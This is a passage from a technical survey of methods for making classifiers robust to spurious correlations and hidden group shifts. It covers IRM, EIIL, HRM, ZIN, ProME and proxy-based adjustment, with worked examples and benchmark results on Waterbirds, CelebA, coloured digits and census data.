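| Highest-loss examples at each step | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |

Without the labels, JTT lost 24 points on Waterbirds and 40 on CelebA. Choosing settings by average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker regularisation, which help a network memorise the minority. A small number of labels can be enough, as JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation images, though it fell to 76.0% with half as many. But a developer must know which feature is spurious before labelling any images.

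The labels help ordinary training too, as Idrissi and colleagues' comparison showed. In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) report that ordinary training reaches worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA with labelled validation data, and 72.6% and 47.2% without. The lower figures are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, who say they did tune with group labels, so the breadth of the hyperparameter search probably explains part of the difference. Well-tuned ordinary training still matches JTT on Waterbirds and comes within about three points of it on CelebA.

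Later comparisons often keep this advantage. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used true group labels to choose the final version of every model, even for methods designed to work without those labels. This treats the methods equally, but the scores may be higher than a developer without labels could achieve.

Some methods try to replace the validation labels. *Just Mix Once* (2022) chose its model by average accuracy and scored only about 5% lower on Waterbirds than JTT tuned on group labels. But average accuracy is an unusually good guide on Waterbirds because the validation set has larger minority groups.

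In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) retrain a network's last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class. To choose that number, they split the validation data into artificial environments in which the network's outputs relate differently to the labels, and use the accuracy in the worst one. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, compared with 89.4% and 84.6% when they used the true groups to choose the number. In a task with two spurious features, using the artificial environments worked better than using labels that covered only one of those features.

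The artificial environments are informative only if they differ in their mix of groups. On datasets with strong spurious features, the minority's share differed between environments by 28.7 percentage points on average. The difference was less than 2 points in the classes that Ghaznavi and colleagues report for CivilComments and MultiNLI, and they do not recommend the method for such data.

Tsirigotis and colleagues use a second network's predictions in place of the spurious feature and measure accuracy for each combination of true class and the class that network predicts. They reached 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without group labels at any stage. If the second network fits all the data, its predictions equal the true labels and the measure becomes ordinary accuracy. They reduce this risk by limiting the second network to a linear classifier on features learned without labels.

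Estimated groups can also be useless for choosing among models. Delzer and Bender tried this on a dataset called Follicles, where validation scores were an unreliable guide to test performance even with true group labels. With estimated labels, the scores had no meaningful relation to test performance, and choosing by them was about as good as picking a model at random.

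## Can stable relations be identified from pooled data alone?

Clustering and error sets are meant to recover the groups, whereas invariant learning is meant to use only features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. An environment is a source or condition of data collection, such as one hospital or one year. In Waterbirds, invariant learning would use the bird and not the background. Such a predictor should keep working when the mix of environments changes, and even in environments that the training data did not include.

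### Invariant risk minimisation

The best-known method is invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It needs data with a recorded environment e for every example. IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which computes features from the inputs, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. With R_e for the average loss in environment e, the goal is

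min over Φ and w of Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), such that w minimises R_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e

The condition means that refitting the classifier on any single environment would not improve it there. The condition generally fails if Φ contains a feature whose relation to the outcome varies across environments.

In one of their examples, X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect. X₁ has variance σ², Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a slope of 1 in both environments. Regressing Y on both inputs gives X₂ a coefficient of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, so only the regression on X₁ is stable. However, its squared error is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second, compared with less than 1 in each when the regression uses both inputs. Using X₁ alone is therefore worthwhile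 only if the relation between X₂ and Y breaks down later.

Solving the problem exactly would mean refitting the classifier for every candidate Φ. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier at the number 1 and minimises

Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The derivative is zero if scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the loss in environment e. The constant λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy.

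### The coloured-digit test

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. They flipped 25% of the labels at random, then coloured each digit red or green. The probability that the colour matched the resulting label depended on the environment.

| Environment | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 75% | 80% |
| Training 2 | 75% | 90% |
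| Test | 75% | 10% |

In the pooled training data, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape only 75%, so ordinary training produces a model that relies on colour. That model's accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test set, compared with 70.8% in training and 66.9% on the test set for IRM. A network given only grey images scored 73.0% on the test set, where the best possible score using shape alone is 75%.

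A simplified calculation shows how the penalty detects colour. Code labels and colours as +1 or −1, use squared error, and let the prediction be c times the colour. If colour matches the label with probability a, the derivative is 2c² − 2c(2a − 1), which is zero at c = 0 and c = 2a − 1. The nonzero solution is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so only c = 0 makes the derivative zero in both. For shape, the nonzero solution is 0.5 in both environments.

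### How different must the environments be?

The method depends on the spurious relation varying between training environments, as *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) emphasises in a study of text classification. Splitting a dataset randomly in half would not help, because both halves have the same distribution. For linear models with d inputs and a representation of rank r (roughly, r separate features), Arjovsky and colleagues prove that more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments are enough. With 10 inputs and a rank of 5, eight such environments are enough. They call this result pessimistic, since two environments were enough for the digits.

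Two environments can also be too few to identify the stable features. *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which 90% of the cats are photographed in water and 90% of the dogs on grass in both environments. The photographer's signature is also correlated with the animal, but the correlation reverses between the two environments. Comparing them therefore rules out the signature as a stable feature but not the background. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) constructs cases where two environments leave two possible sets of stable features and adding a third environment leaves only one.

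Several recent papers give conditions for identifying stable relations from multiple environments. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that a full-rank condition is sufficient in its setting, because each spurious component then shows up in some difference between environments. If the environments are too similar, recovery is statistically impossible. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds that spurious inputs must not be able to compensate exactly for a missing stable input. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that the direct causes of Y always form a stable set if the process that produces Y is the same everywhere. Singling out that set takes two more assumptions, one to rule out stable sets that contain only some of the causes and one to rule out stable sets that include effects of Y.

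IRMv1 can fail even when the environments contain enough information to identify the stable predictor. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a version of the digit test with two binary inputs, shape and colour. IRMv1 can miss the stable predictor when label noise is 10% and colour mismatches the label 20% of the time in one environment and 25% in the other.

### Splitting the data to expose a biased model

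Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, extended the approach to data without environment labels. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Keep it fixed, and give every training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRM penalty as large as possible.
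3. Train a new model on the resulting environments, with IRM or group DRO.

Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, splitting the examples into two environments by whether that feature matches the label violates stability as much as possible. On the digits, colour then always matches the label in one environment and never does in the other. Shape still matches the label 75% of the time in both, because the colour errors are independent of the label noise. IRM can therefore discard colour and keep shape.

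| Data | Ordinary training | EIIL | True environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (group DRO) |

EIIL did slightly better than IRM on the digits, probably because a contrast between 100% and 0% is easier to learn from than one between 80% and 90%. Creager and colleagues call their results an optimistic view of invariant learning because they reused settings that earlier researchers had tuned with some validation data.

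They also varied the share of flipped labels. EIIL matched or beat IRM when the share was above 20%. When it was below 10%, ordinary training did well and EIIL failed. With so few flipped labels, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so the reference model learns shape. EIIL then splits the data by whether shape matches the label, and the new model learns to ignore shape, the feature it should have used. When they supplied a reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

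### Alternating between clusters and features

Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM), the method of Liu and colleagues, has no fixed reference model. It assumes that every input is either stable or variable, and repeats two steps. The first clusters the examples by how the variable inputs ψ relate to the outcome, which differs from GEORGE's clustering by position in feature space. It fits K prediction functions f₁, …, f_K with shares q₁, …, q_K by minimising

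−(1/N) Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ · Normal(yᵢ; fⱼ(ψᵢ), σ²)

An example probably belongs to cluster j if fⱼ predicts its outcome well. The second step treats the clusters as environments and selects inputs that predict the outcome well and in the same way in all of them. The inputs it leaves out become the variable inputs for the next round. In the first round, HRM treats every input as variable.

In one simulation, 95% of the 2,000 training examples came from an environment where a spurious input was positively related to the outcome, and the rest came from one where the relation was negative. Across ten test environments, HRM had an average error of 0.449 and a worst error of 0.465. Ordinary training had errors of 0.510 and 0.608, and IRM, when given the true environments, had errors of 0.456 and 0.472. HRM with one round had errors of 0.488 and 0.577, so the repetition helped. On real data about car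 insurance, income and house prices, HRM did best in 16 of 18 test environments, although the researchers had created the shift in the insurance data.

HRM assumes that the stable inputs reduce prediction error at least as much when a predictor trained on one source in the mixture is applied to another as they do within a single source. In other words, it assumes that the relations that differ most between clusters are the spurious ones. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the method to features that a neural network learns, for data such as images, where the raw inputs don't divide into stable and variable ones.

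### Two processes that give the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that methods of this kind need some such assumption. They define stable features as the direct causes of Y. In their first example, X₁ is a digit's shape, X₂ its colour and Y its label, each either 0 or 1, and there are two environments of equal size.

Process A is the coloured-digit test, in which the relation between shape and label is stable. Shape, X₁, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label, Y, equals X₁ with probability 0.75 in both environments. Colour, X₂, equals Y with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.9 in the second.

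In process B, colour is stable. X₂ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Y equals X₂ with probability 0.85. X₁ equals Y with probability 0.8 in the first environment and 0.7 in the second.

When the environments are pooled, colour matches the label with an average probability of 0.85 in process A, and shape matches it with an average probability of 0.75 in process B. The joint probabilities are therefore the same:

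| Matches the label | Process A | Process B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 | 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 | 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 | 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 |

Each column adds up to 1, and both labels are equally common in each row. No amount of pooled data can distinguish the two processes. Environment labels make them easy to tell apart, because only shape's match rate stays constant across environments in process A, and only colour's does in process B.

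The general theorem covers any pooled distribution P(X,Y) with stable features X_v and spurious features X_s. Lin and colleagues prove that another process produces the same distribution but counts at least one of the spurious features as stable. With one feature of each kind, the proof swaps their roles:

1. Draw X_s from its own distribution, and treat it as the cause.
2. Draw Y from P(Y|X_s), using a random number η₁.
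3. Draw X_v from P(X_v|Y,X_s), using a second random number η₂.

The product P(X_s) P(Y|X_s) P(X_v|Y,X_s) is the original joint distribution, because any joint distribution can be factorised in any order. Sorting the cases by η₂ creates environments for the new process in which the relation between X_v and Y varies but the relation between X_s and Y does not. With several stable features, the proof swaps only one of them.

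### The matching experiment

Lin and colleagues then built a second set of coloured digits using process B. In its test set, shape matches the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
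| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from Failure, which trains a biased network alongside a second one, did better when colour was stable, and EIIL did better when shape was stable. Only IRM did well on both, because it alone used environment labels. The training accuracies also fit the theorem. Each method without environment labels had nearly the same training accuracy on the two datasets (72.5% and 74.0% for EIIL), while IRM's were 71.4% and 84.9%.

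The match rates explain why a method without environment labels cannot do well on both tests. Suppose a predictor gives the shared answer when shape and colour agree, and follows colour in a fraction c of the images where they disagree. Its test accuracy is 0.75 − 0.65c if shape is stable and 0.10 + 0.75c if colour is stable, so no value of c gives more than 45% on both tests. EIIL's 67.2% on the first test implies c = 0.12, which predicts 19% on the second test, close to the 17.8% it scored. For ordinary training, the same calculation predicts 80% on the second test, and it scored 80.1%.

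EIIL or HRM may still work on a given dataset despite the theorem. EIIL needs the spurious feature to be easier to learn than the stable one, and in photographs the background may well be easier to learn than the object. But a developer cannot confirm from the pooled data alone that the easier feature is the spurious one, and has to know this from another source.

### Time, place and other auxiliary variables

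Full environment labels are not the only remedy. Lin and colleagues show that an auxiliary variable T, such as the time or place of each observation, can be enough. Their method, ZIN, learns a function ρ(T) that divides the examples into K environments, two by default. It chooses the division that makes the current features look as unstable as possible, while the predictor tries to be accurate and stable:

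min over Φ, w, max over ρ, w₁, …, w_K of R(w,Φ) + λ Σ_k [R_k(w,Φ) − R_k(w_k,Φ)]

R is the average loss over all the data, and R_k is the part that comes from environment k. The term in brackets is how much the loss falls when environment k gets its own classifier w_k, and it is zero if the shared classifier is already the best one for that environment. EIIL can assign each example to environments freely, whereas ZIN must give the same assignment to all examples with the same T.

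The method identifies the stable features under two conditions. H(Y|X) stands for the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

- **The stable features remain stable.** For every division ρ, H(Y|X_v, ρ(T)) = H(Y|X_v). Once the stable features are known, T carries no further information about the outcome.
- **Every spurious feature is exposed.** For each spurious feature X_s, some division ρ gives H(Y|X_s) − H(Y|X_s, ρ(T)) ≥ C, where C is a positive constant.

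In process A, with the true environment as T, uncertainty about the label given shape is 0.811 bits whether or not the environment is known. Uncertainty about the label given colour falls from 0.610 to 0.595 bits when the environment is known. Both conditions hold, but the second holds by only 0.015 bits, so a small sample might not reveal the difference.

The proof also assumes that the model is flexible enough, that each feature adds information of its own, and that adding a feature cannot hide another's instability. Under similar technical assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary. ZIN discards stable features if the first condition fails and keeps a spurious feature if the second fails.

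The first condition rules out any T that is a direct cause or effect of Y. It also rules out divisions that can depend on the label itself or treat each example separately, as EIIL's can. Such a division could put all examples labeled 0 in one environment and all those labeled 1 in the other, which would make every feature look unstable. A developer cannot fully check the condition from data, because it refers to the stable features the method is supposed to find.

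Hidden groups can also violate it. In the diabetes version of the kidney clinic example, the risk at a given blood pressure rises with the share of southern patients. If that share changes over time, blood pressure, the only input, has no stable relation to the disease.

The table compares ZIN with other methods. Higher accuracy is better, but lower squared error is better.

| Task | Auxiliary variable | Ordinary training | EIIL | ZIN | IRM, given environments |
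|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drift, worst accuracy | Time | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| House prices, worst squared error | Year built | 0.67 | 1.39 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Smiling in CelebA, worst accuracy | Seven other attributes | 47.6% | 50.5% | 67.3% | 75.0% |
| Land cover in Africa, accuracy | Location | 58.3% | 64.8% | 66.1% | – |

In the simulation, the spurious feature matched the label 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. ZIN recovered nearly all the benefit of knowing the true environments, while HRM's accuracy stayed at 50%, no better than guessing. The house-price data has no true environments, so IRM used ten-year periods instead.

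ZIN's performance depended on the choice of auxiliary variable. On CelebA, where gender was the spurious feature, it scored 47.6% with one attribute, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with all seven. For land cover, climate data gave 62.5%, less than location, and Lin and colleagues point out that climate helps predict land cover, which violates the first condition. One of the seven CelebA attributes, high cheekbones, may violate it too, since smiling raises the cheeks. ZIN still improved on ordinary training in both cases, so the method can still help when the violation is moderate.

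### ProME

Researchers continue to infer environments from pooled data. In August 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) presented a method called *ProME*. It trains a network briefly in the ordinary way and averages the features of each class to get a typical example, or prototype. Each training example then gets a margin:

margin = (similarity to its own class's prototype) − (similarity to the other class's prototype)

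Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. ProME splits the examples at the median margin and treats the two halves as environments. It then continues training with the IRM penalty and a second penalty on the difference in loss between the halves, saving several versions of the network. It refits the last layer of each version on validation data that has group labels and is balanced across groups, then keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

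The key assumption is that the network learns the spurious feature first, so examples where that feature points to the wrong label have lower margins. Wang and colleagues prove this for features made up of a relevant part, a spurious part and noise, provided that the prototypes differ along the spurious part. If the noise is small enough and these conflicting examples are a minority, they all fall in the low-margin half.

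Only 5% of the Waterbirds training images have a mismatched background. A median split can at most double that share, so mismatched images can make up no more than 10% of the low-margin half. Wang and colleagues report 68%, but that figure seems to describe test images, where half the backgrounds are mismatched. For the training images, they report a balanced accuracy of 0.74, which is the average of the share of mismatched images in the low-margin half and the share of matched images in the high-margin half. This implies that about 96% of the mismatched images are in the low-margin half, along with nearly half of the matched ones.

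ProME reached worst-group accuracies of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. An earlier method, which retrains only the last layer of an ordinary network and uses the same kind of validation labels, came within about one percentage point of ProME on Waterbirds and CelebA, but not on CivilComments. A comparison of four variants on Waterbirds suggests that the inferred environments contribute little to the final score.

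| Variant | Worst group, before refitting the last layer | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by margins from a separate, fixed network | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| No invariance penalties | 73.0% | 90.7% |

The penalties raised accuracy by about 6 points before last-layer refitting but made no visible difference after it. In a shorter run on CivilComments, the final scores of the four variants differed by only 0.34 points. ProME's lead of more than 8 points on that dataset is therefore unlikely to come from its environments. Differences in training between the published studies may explain part of it.

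The group labels in the validation data also add information that the pooled data lacks. On data from process B, a briefly trained network would probably follow colour, because colour matches the label more often than shape does. The low-margin half would then contain the images where colour disagrees with the label, and the penalties would push the network away from colour, the only stable feature. The validation labels might correct this, but only if whoever defined the groups already knew that shape was the spurious feature.

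## What if the right prediction depends on the hidden group?

The methods in the last section look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere, but sometimes there are none. In the diabetes version of the kidney clinic example, patients with high blood pressure have a risk of 10% in the north and 40% in the south. Their average risk is 23% at the first clinic and 38% at the second, so no single prediction is right at both.

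A simulation by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues shows how much worse a fixed prediction rule can perform when the share of a hidden group changes. They trained one model on data in which 10% of cases belonged to the group, and another on data in which 90% did. The first model had an AUC of 0.956 on its own mix and 0.686 on the other mix. The second had 0.919 on its own mix and 0.761 on the other. A developer can respond by removing the group's influence from the prediction, which still gives one rule for everyone, or by estimating the new mix and adjusting the predictions to it.

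### Adjusting for a confounder that is predicted with error

Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, took the route of removing the influence. One of their tasks was to tell from people's tweets whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. If most of the women in the training data live in one city, a classifier learns to treat words that women use more often as signs of that city. The remedy is back-door adjustment, a formula from causal inference:

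p(y|x) = Σ_z p(y|x,z) p(z)

The researchers add gender z to the inputs and fit a logistic regression. They then predict each new user's city twice, once as if the user were a man and once as if the user were a woman, and average the two predictions, weighting each by that gender's share of the training data. Because the gender input accounts for much of the correlation between gender and city, the model gives the words less weight as signs of gender.

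The formula uses p(z) where an ordinary prediction would use p(z|x), so by design it ignores what the tweets reveal about gender. Ignoring it makes sense in their experiments, where the shares of men and women stay fixed and only the correlation between gender and city changes. The formula works less well when the mix of groups changes. For a patient with high blood pressure at the first kidney clinic, the adjusted risk would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, which is too low at both clinics.

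Twitter does not record gender, so Landeiro and Culotta predicted it with a separate classifier. Its errors weaken the correlation between gender and city, an effect known as attenuation bias. Suppose both variables are evenly split and their true correlation is 0.6. If the classifier gets 20% of genders wrong at random, the observed correlation is only 0.36, and the adjustment removes too little. The researchers estimate the true correlation r from the observed one r′:

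r = r′ √(1 + V_e/V_z)

V_e is the variance of the classifier's errors, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. V_z is the variance of true gender, which they estimate as the variance of the predictions minus V_e, or 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. The square root is then 1.67, which restores the correlation to 0.6. Finally, they change some predicted genders until the correlation with city matches this estimate, while keeping the gender labels as plausible as possible.

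They compared this correction with removing users whose predicted gender was uncertain. The table shows the standard deviation of the city classifier's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) across different correlations between gender and city. Lower values mean steadier performance.

| F1 of the gender classifier | No correction | Uncertain users removed | Correlation matched |
|---|---|---|---|
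| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.061 | 0.021 |
| 0.670 | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.095 | 0.124 |

With the best gender classifier, matching the correlation raised F1 by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme changes and did about as well as using true gender. Once the gender classifier's F1 fell below about 0.65, the correction hurt performance more than it helped. In a second task, identifying smokers, the adjusted classifiers scored about 5 points lower than the best alternative when the correlation was the same in training and testing.

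The method needs a separate set of users whose gender is known, so developers can use it only for confounders they can name and label in other data.

### Recovering the groups from a proxy and a concept

To adapt to a new mix, the clinic could use the reweighting rule from the first section, but its records contain none of the terms it needs: each group's risk p(Y|X,z), its probability p(z|X) and the change in its share, q(z)/p(z). Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that two more variables in the training data can be enough to recover all three. One is a proxy W, which must be related to the other variables only through the group. The other is a concept C, a summary through which the inputs affect the outcome, such as a doctor's note on the spread of an infection. The training data must contain X, C, Y and W, but the clinic needs only X from the new setting.

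A small invented example shows why this works. Take patients who all have the same doctor's note, half of them from each district. High blood pressure affects 25% of the northerners and 75% of the southerners. The proxy is the patient's telephone area code, which is southern for 20% of northerners and 80% of southerners. Among these patients, the risk of disease is 10% in the north and 40% in the south, whatever their blood pressure. The clinic sees only these frequencies:

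| Blood pressure | All, northern code | All, southern code | Ill, northern code | Ill, southern code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.325 | 0.175 | 0.0400 | 0.0475 |
| High | 0.175 | 0.325 | 0.0400 | 0.1225 |

Let A be the 2 × 2 matrix of frequencies for all patients and B the one for ill patients. Because area code and blood pressure are unrelated within a district, the matrices factorise as

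A = K L and B = K D L

K combines each district's share with its blood pressures, L holds the distribution of area codes in each district, and D has the two risks on its diagonal. K cancels in A⁻¹B = L⁻¹DL, so A⁻¹B has the same eigenvalues as D, 0.1 and 0.4. This recovers the risk in each district from records that don't include districts. The eigenvectors give L, the 80/20 and 20/80 splits of area codes.

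Once L is known, the clinic can work out p(z|X) from the area codes of patients with each blood pressure, and the remaining terms follow. The clinic estimates the new proportions from unlabelled patients, as black-box shift estimation does for classes. The groups come out unnamed and in an arbitrary order, but this doesn't matter because the rule sums over all of them. To move to another clinic, the developer re-estimates the proportions without retraining.

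The proof assumes that X and W each have at least as many categories as there are groups, and that the matrices have enough rank to be inverted. An area code equally common in both districts would make A impossible to invert. The risks given C must also differ between groups, or the eigenvectors are not unique. Every group in the new setting must occur in the training data. The most restrictive condition is probably that X affects Y only through C. In the kidney clinic, high blood pressure damages the kidneys directly, so the clinic would need a record that captured all of that effect.

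For continuous data, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues built the assumed structure into a neural network. In the simulation at the start of this section, the network raised the AUC on the new mix from 0.686 to 0.813, compared with 0.917 when they adjusted for the true groups. The usual weights for covariate shift lowered the AUC to 0.327, worse than chance. A network without the assumed structure reached 0.673, so the extra variables alone did not help. When the proxy was very noisy, a continuous version of the eigenvalue method did worse than no adaptation. The researchers designed the data to satisfy their assumptions, so these results show that adaptation is possible but not how often real data meet those assumptions.

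### One expert for each hidden group

Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, dropped the concept and kept a single proxy S. Several data sources can take the proxy's place if their mixes of groups differ, and only one of them needs outcomes. The method has four steps:

1. Train a network to estimate P(Z|X), using the relation P(S|X) = Σ_z P(S|z) P(z|X).
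2. Train one expert per group to predict Y. The experts share all layers of a network except the last, and P(Z|X) determines how much each one contributes.
3. Estimate the new group proportions from unlabelled inputs, again by black-box shift estimation.
4. Multiply each group's probability by the ratio of its new share to its old one, rescale, and combine the experts.

Suppose group 1's share rises from 5% to 95%. In training, an input x had a 20% chance of belonging to group 1. The expert for group 0 predicts 0.9 and the expert for group 1 predicts 0.2, so the combined prediction in training is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. The new share of group 1 is 19 times the old one, and that of group 0 is 1/19 of the old one. The probability that x belongs to group 1 becomes

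(0.2 × 19) / (0.2 × 19 + 0.8/19) = 0.989

The new prediction is 0.011 × 0.9 + 0.989 × 0.2, or about 0.21. Neither expert has changed.

A shift this large multiplies the odds of belonging to group 1 by 361, so small errors in P(Z|X) matter. An input with a 1% chance of belonging to group 1 in training has a 78% chance after the shift. If the true chance in training was 0.1%, it is only 27% after the shift.

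### What one proxy can identify

Prashant and colleagues assume that S and X are independent within each group. They also assume that the matrix of probabilities P(S|Z) has rank equal to the number of groups. The proxy S therefore needs at least as many values as there are groups, so a yes-or-no proxy can distinguish at most two. The rank assumption also means that no group's distribution of S can be a linear combination of the others'.

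Under the weak-overlap assumption, every group i has some input x with P(Z=i|x) ≥ η, where η is more than one half. This limits which group rates fit the data. For example, suppose there are two groups and a yes-or-no proxy is positive for between 30% and 80% of cases, depending on the input. The true rates could be 30% in one group and 80% in the other, or they could be 10% and 95%, with every input a mix of the two groups. If each group has some inputs that certainly belong to it, only 30% and 80% are possible.

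When η is below 1, the theorem limits the error in P(Z|X) to the order of

(1 − η) / (2η − 1)

This is 0.01 for η = 0.99 and 0.125 for η = 0.9. For η = 0.6 it is 2, which places no limit on a probability. The researchers argue that η approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, provided each new input adds information about the group. The assumption fails at the first kidney clinic, where blood pressure is the only input. The chance that a patient is a southerner is 43% at high pressure and 11% at normal pressure, so it never exceeds one half.

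In practice, many solutions fit the proxy equally well, and the method chooses between them by penalising each solution according to the group whose proxy distribution is furthest from uniform. In the example, this rules out any rate above 80% for one group. But it does not choose between rates of 20% and 30% for the other group, because only the most extreme group affects the penalty. According to the published theorem, the true solution always has a strictly smaller penalty than the alternatives, but that is false in this example.

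The theorem also covers only P(Z|X), not the experts. At the input in the example, the training outcomes determine the combined prediction of 0.76 but not each expert's prediction. Experts that predict 0.75 and 0.8 also combine to 0.76, but they would give 0.80 after the shift instead of 0.21. The proxy could help determine the separate predictions, because cases with the same input but different proxy values have different chances of belonging to each group. The published procedure does not use the proxy when it trains the experts, so they have to learn from inputs that clearly belong to one group and extrapolate to the rest.

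### Results on synthetic and census data

The table shows accuracy after the shift. The real tasks use records from the American Community Survey, a large census survey.

| Task | Hidden group | Extra information | Ordinary training | Best other method | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Three groups | Synthetic proxy | 0.484 | 0.523 | 0.896 |
| Synthetic | Three groups | Three sources | 0.466 | 0.490 | 0.811 |
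| Employment | Disability | Recorded proxies | 0.670 | 0.702 | 0.709 |
| Public health insurance | Age | Synthetic proxy | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.809 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | State | Synthetic proxy | 0.552 | 0.562 | 0.658 |
| Income | State | Three sources | 0.805 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| Same address a year ago | State | Three sources | 0.755 | 0.751 | 0.758 |

In the synthetic data, the relation between inputs and outcome differs sharply between groups, and no method with a single rule did much better than guessing. This was true even of IRM and group DRO, which had the true groups during training. The result supports the argument that knowing the groups is not enough if the final predictor has to be the same for every mix of groups.

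The gains on census data range from 0.3 to 10.6 percentage points. The smallest is less than the variation between runs (0.8 points), and the largest comes from a task with a synthetic proxy. Only the employment task used real proxies (public insurance and independent living). On that task, the experts beat ordinary training by 3.9 points, but they beat the best other method by 0.7 points, which is also within the variation between runs.

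The researchers also created the shifts. In the tasks with proxies, they reversed a 95-to-5 split between two groups. In the tasks with several sources, they mixed records from California, Puerto Rico and South Dakota in chosen proportions. The method closest to theirs normally uses both a proxy and several sources, so they gave it random noise in place of whichever one a task lacked.

### Proxies that cannot tell some groups apart

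Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, asked what happens when the rank assumption fails. In their motivating example, an inspector grades the quality of drones from several manufacturers but gives some manufacturers the same grade despite real differences. They put all values of the hidden variable that produce the same distribution of the proxy into one class. The average outcome in environment e is then

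E(Y|x,e) = Σ_j π_j(x,e) g_j(x)

where π_j is the probability of class j and g_j is the average outcome in that class. If the training environments mix the classes in sufficiently different ways, the new environment's mix is a weighted combination of theirs. The same weights, applied to the predictions for the training environments, then give the right prediction for the new one. Formally, the matrix of the π_j across environments must have rank equal to the number of classes.

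This replaces a requirement on the proxy with one on the environments, but the outcome must still depend on the hidden variable only through its class. Suppose the inspector gives the same low grade to drones with weak motors and drones with weak batteries, and the two kinds fly at different speeds. If the proportions of the two kinds within the low grade change, g_j changes too, and the proxy does not show it. The researchers note that nobody can test this condition directly.

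Rahiminasab and colleagues compared their method with Prashant and colleagues' on artificial data with a deliberately imperfect proxy. Their method chooses which proxies to collect and uses a few labelled examples from the new setting. At the strongest shift, its average squared error was 0.222, compared with 0.279 for ordinary training with a few such examples and 0.473 for Prashant and colleagues' method. The order was the same at all five strengths of shift. The comparison puts Prashant and colleagues' method at a disadvantage because the hidden variable was continuous and the method had no labels from the new setting. It still shows that a few labels can reduce error more than an adjustment whose assumptions fail.

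### Invariant features or every useful input?

Reddy and colleagues, who measured distribution shifts in eight real datasets, also give a theoretical argument that invariance is not enough under hidden confounding shift. They judge a predictor by the mutual information between the outcome Y and the prediction Ŷ. With φ for the features the predictor computes and E for the environment, their decomposition is equivalent to

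I(Y;Ŷ) = I(φ;Y|E) + I(Y;E) − I(Y;E|φ) − I(φ;Y|Ŷ)

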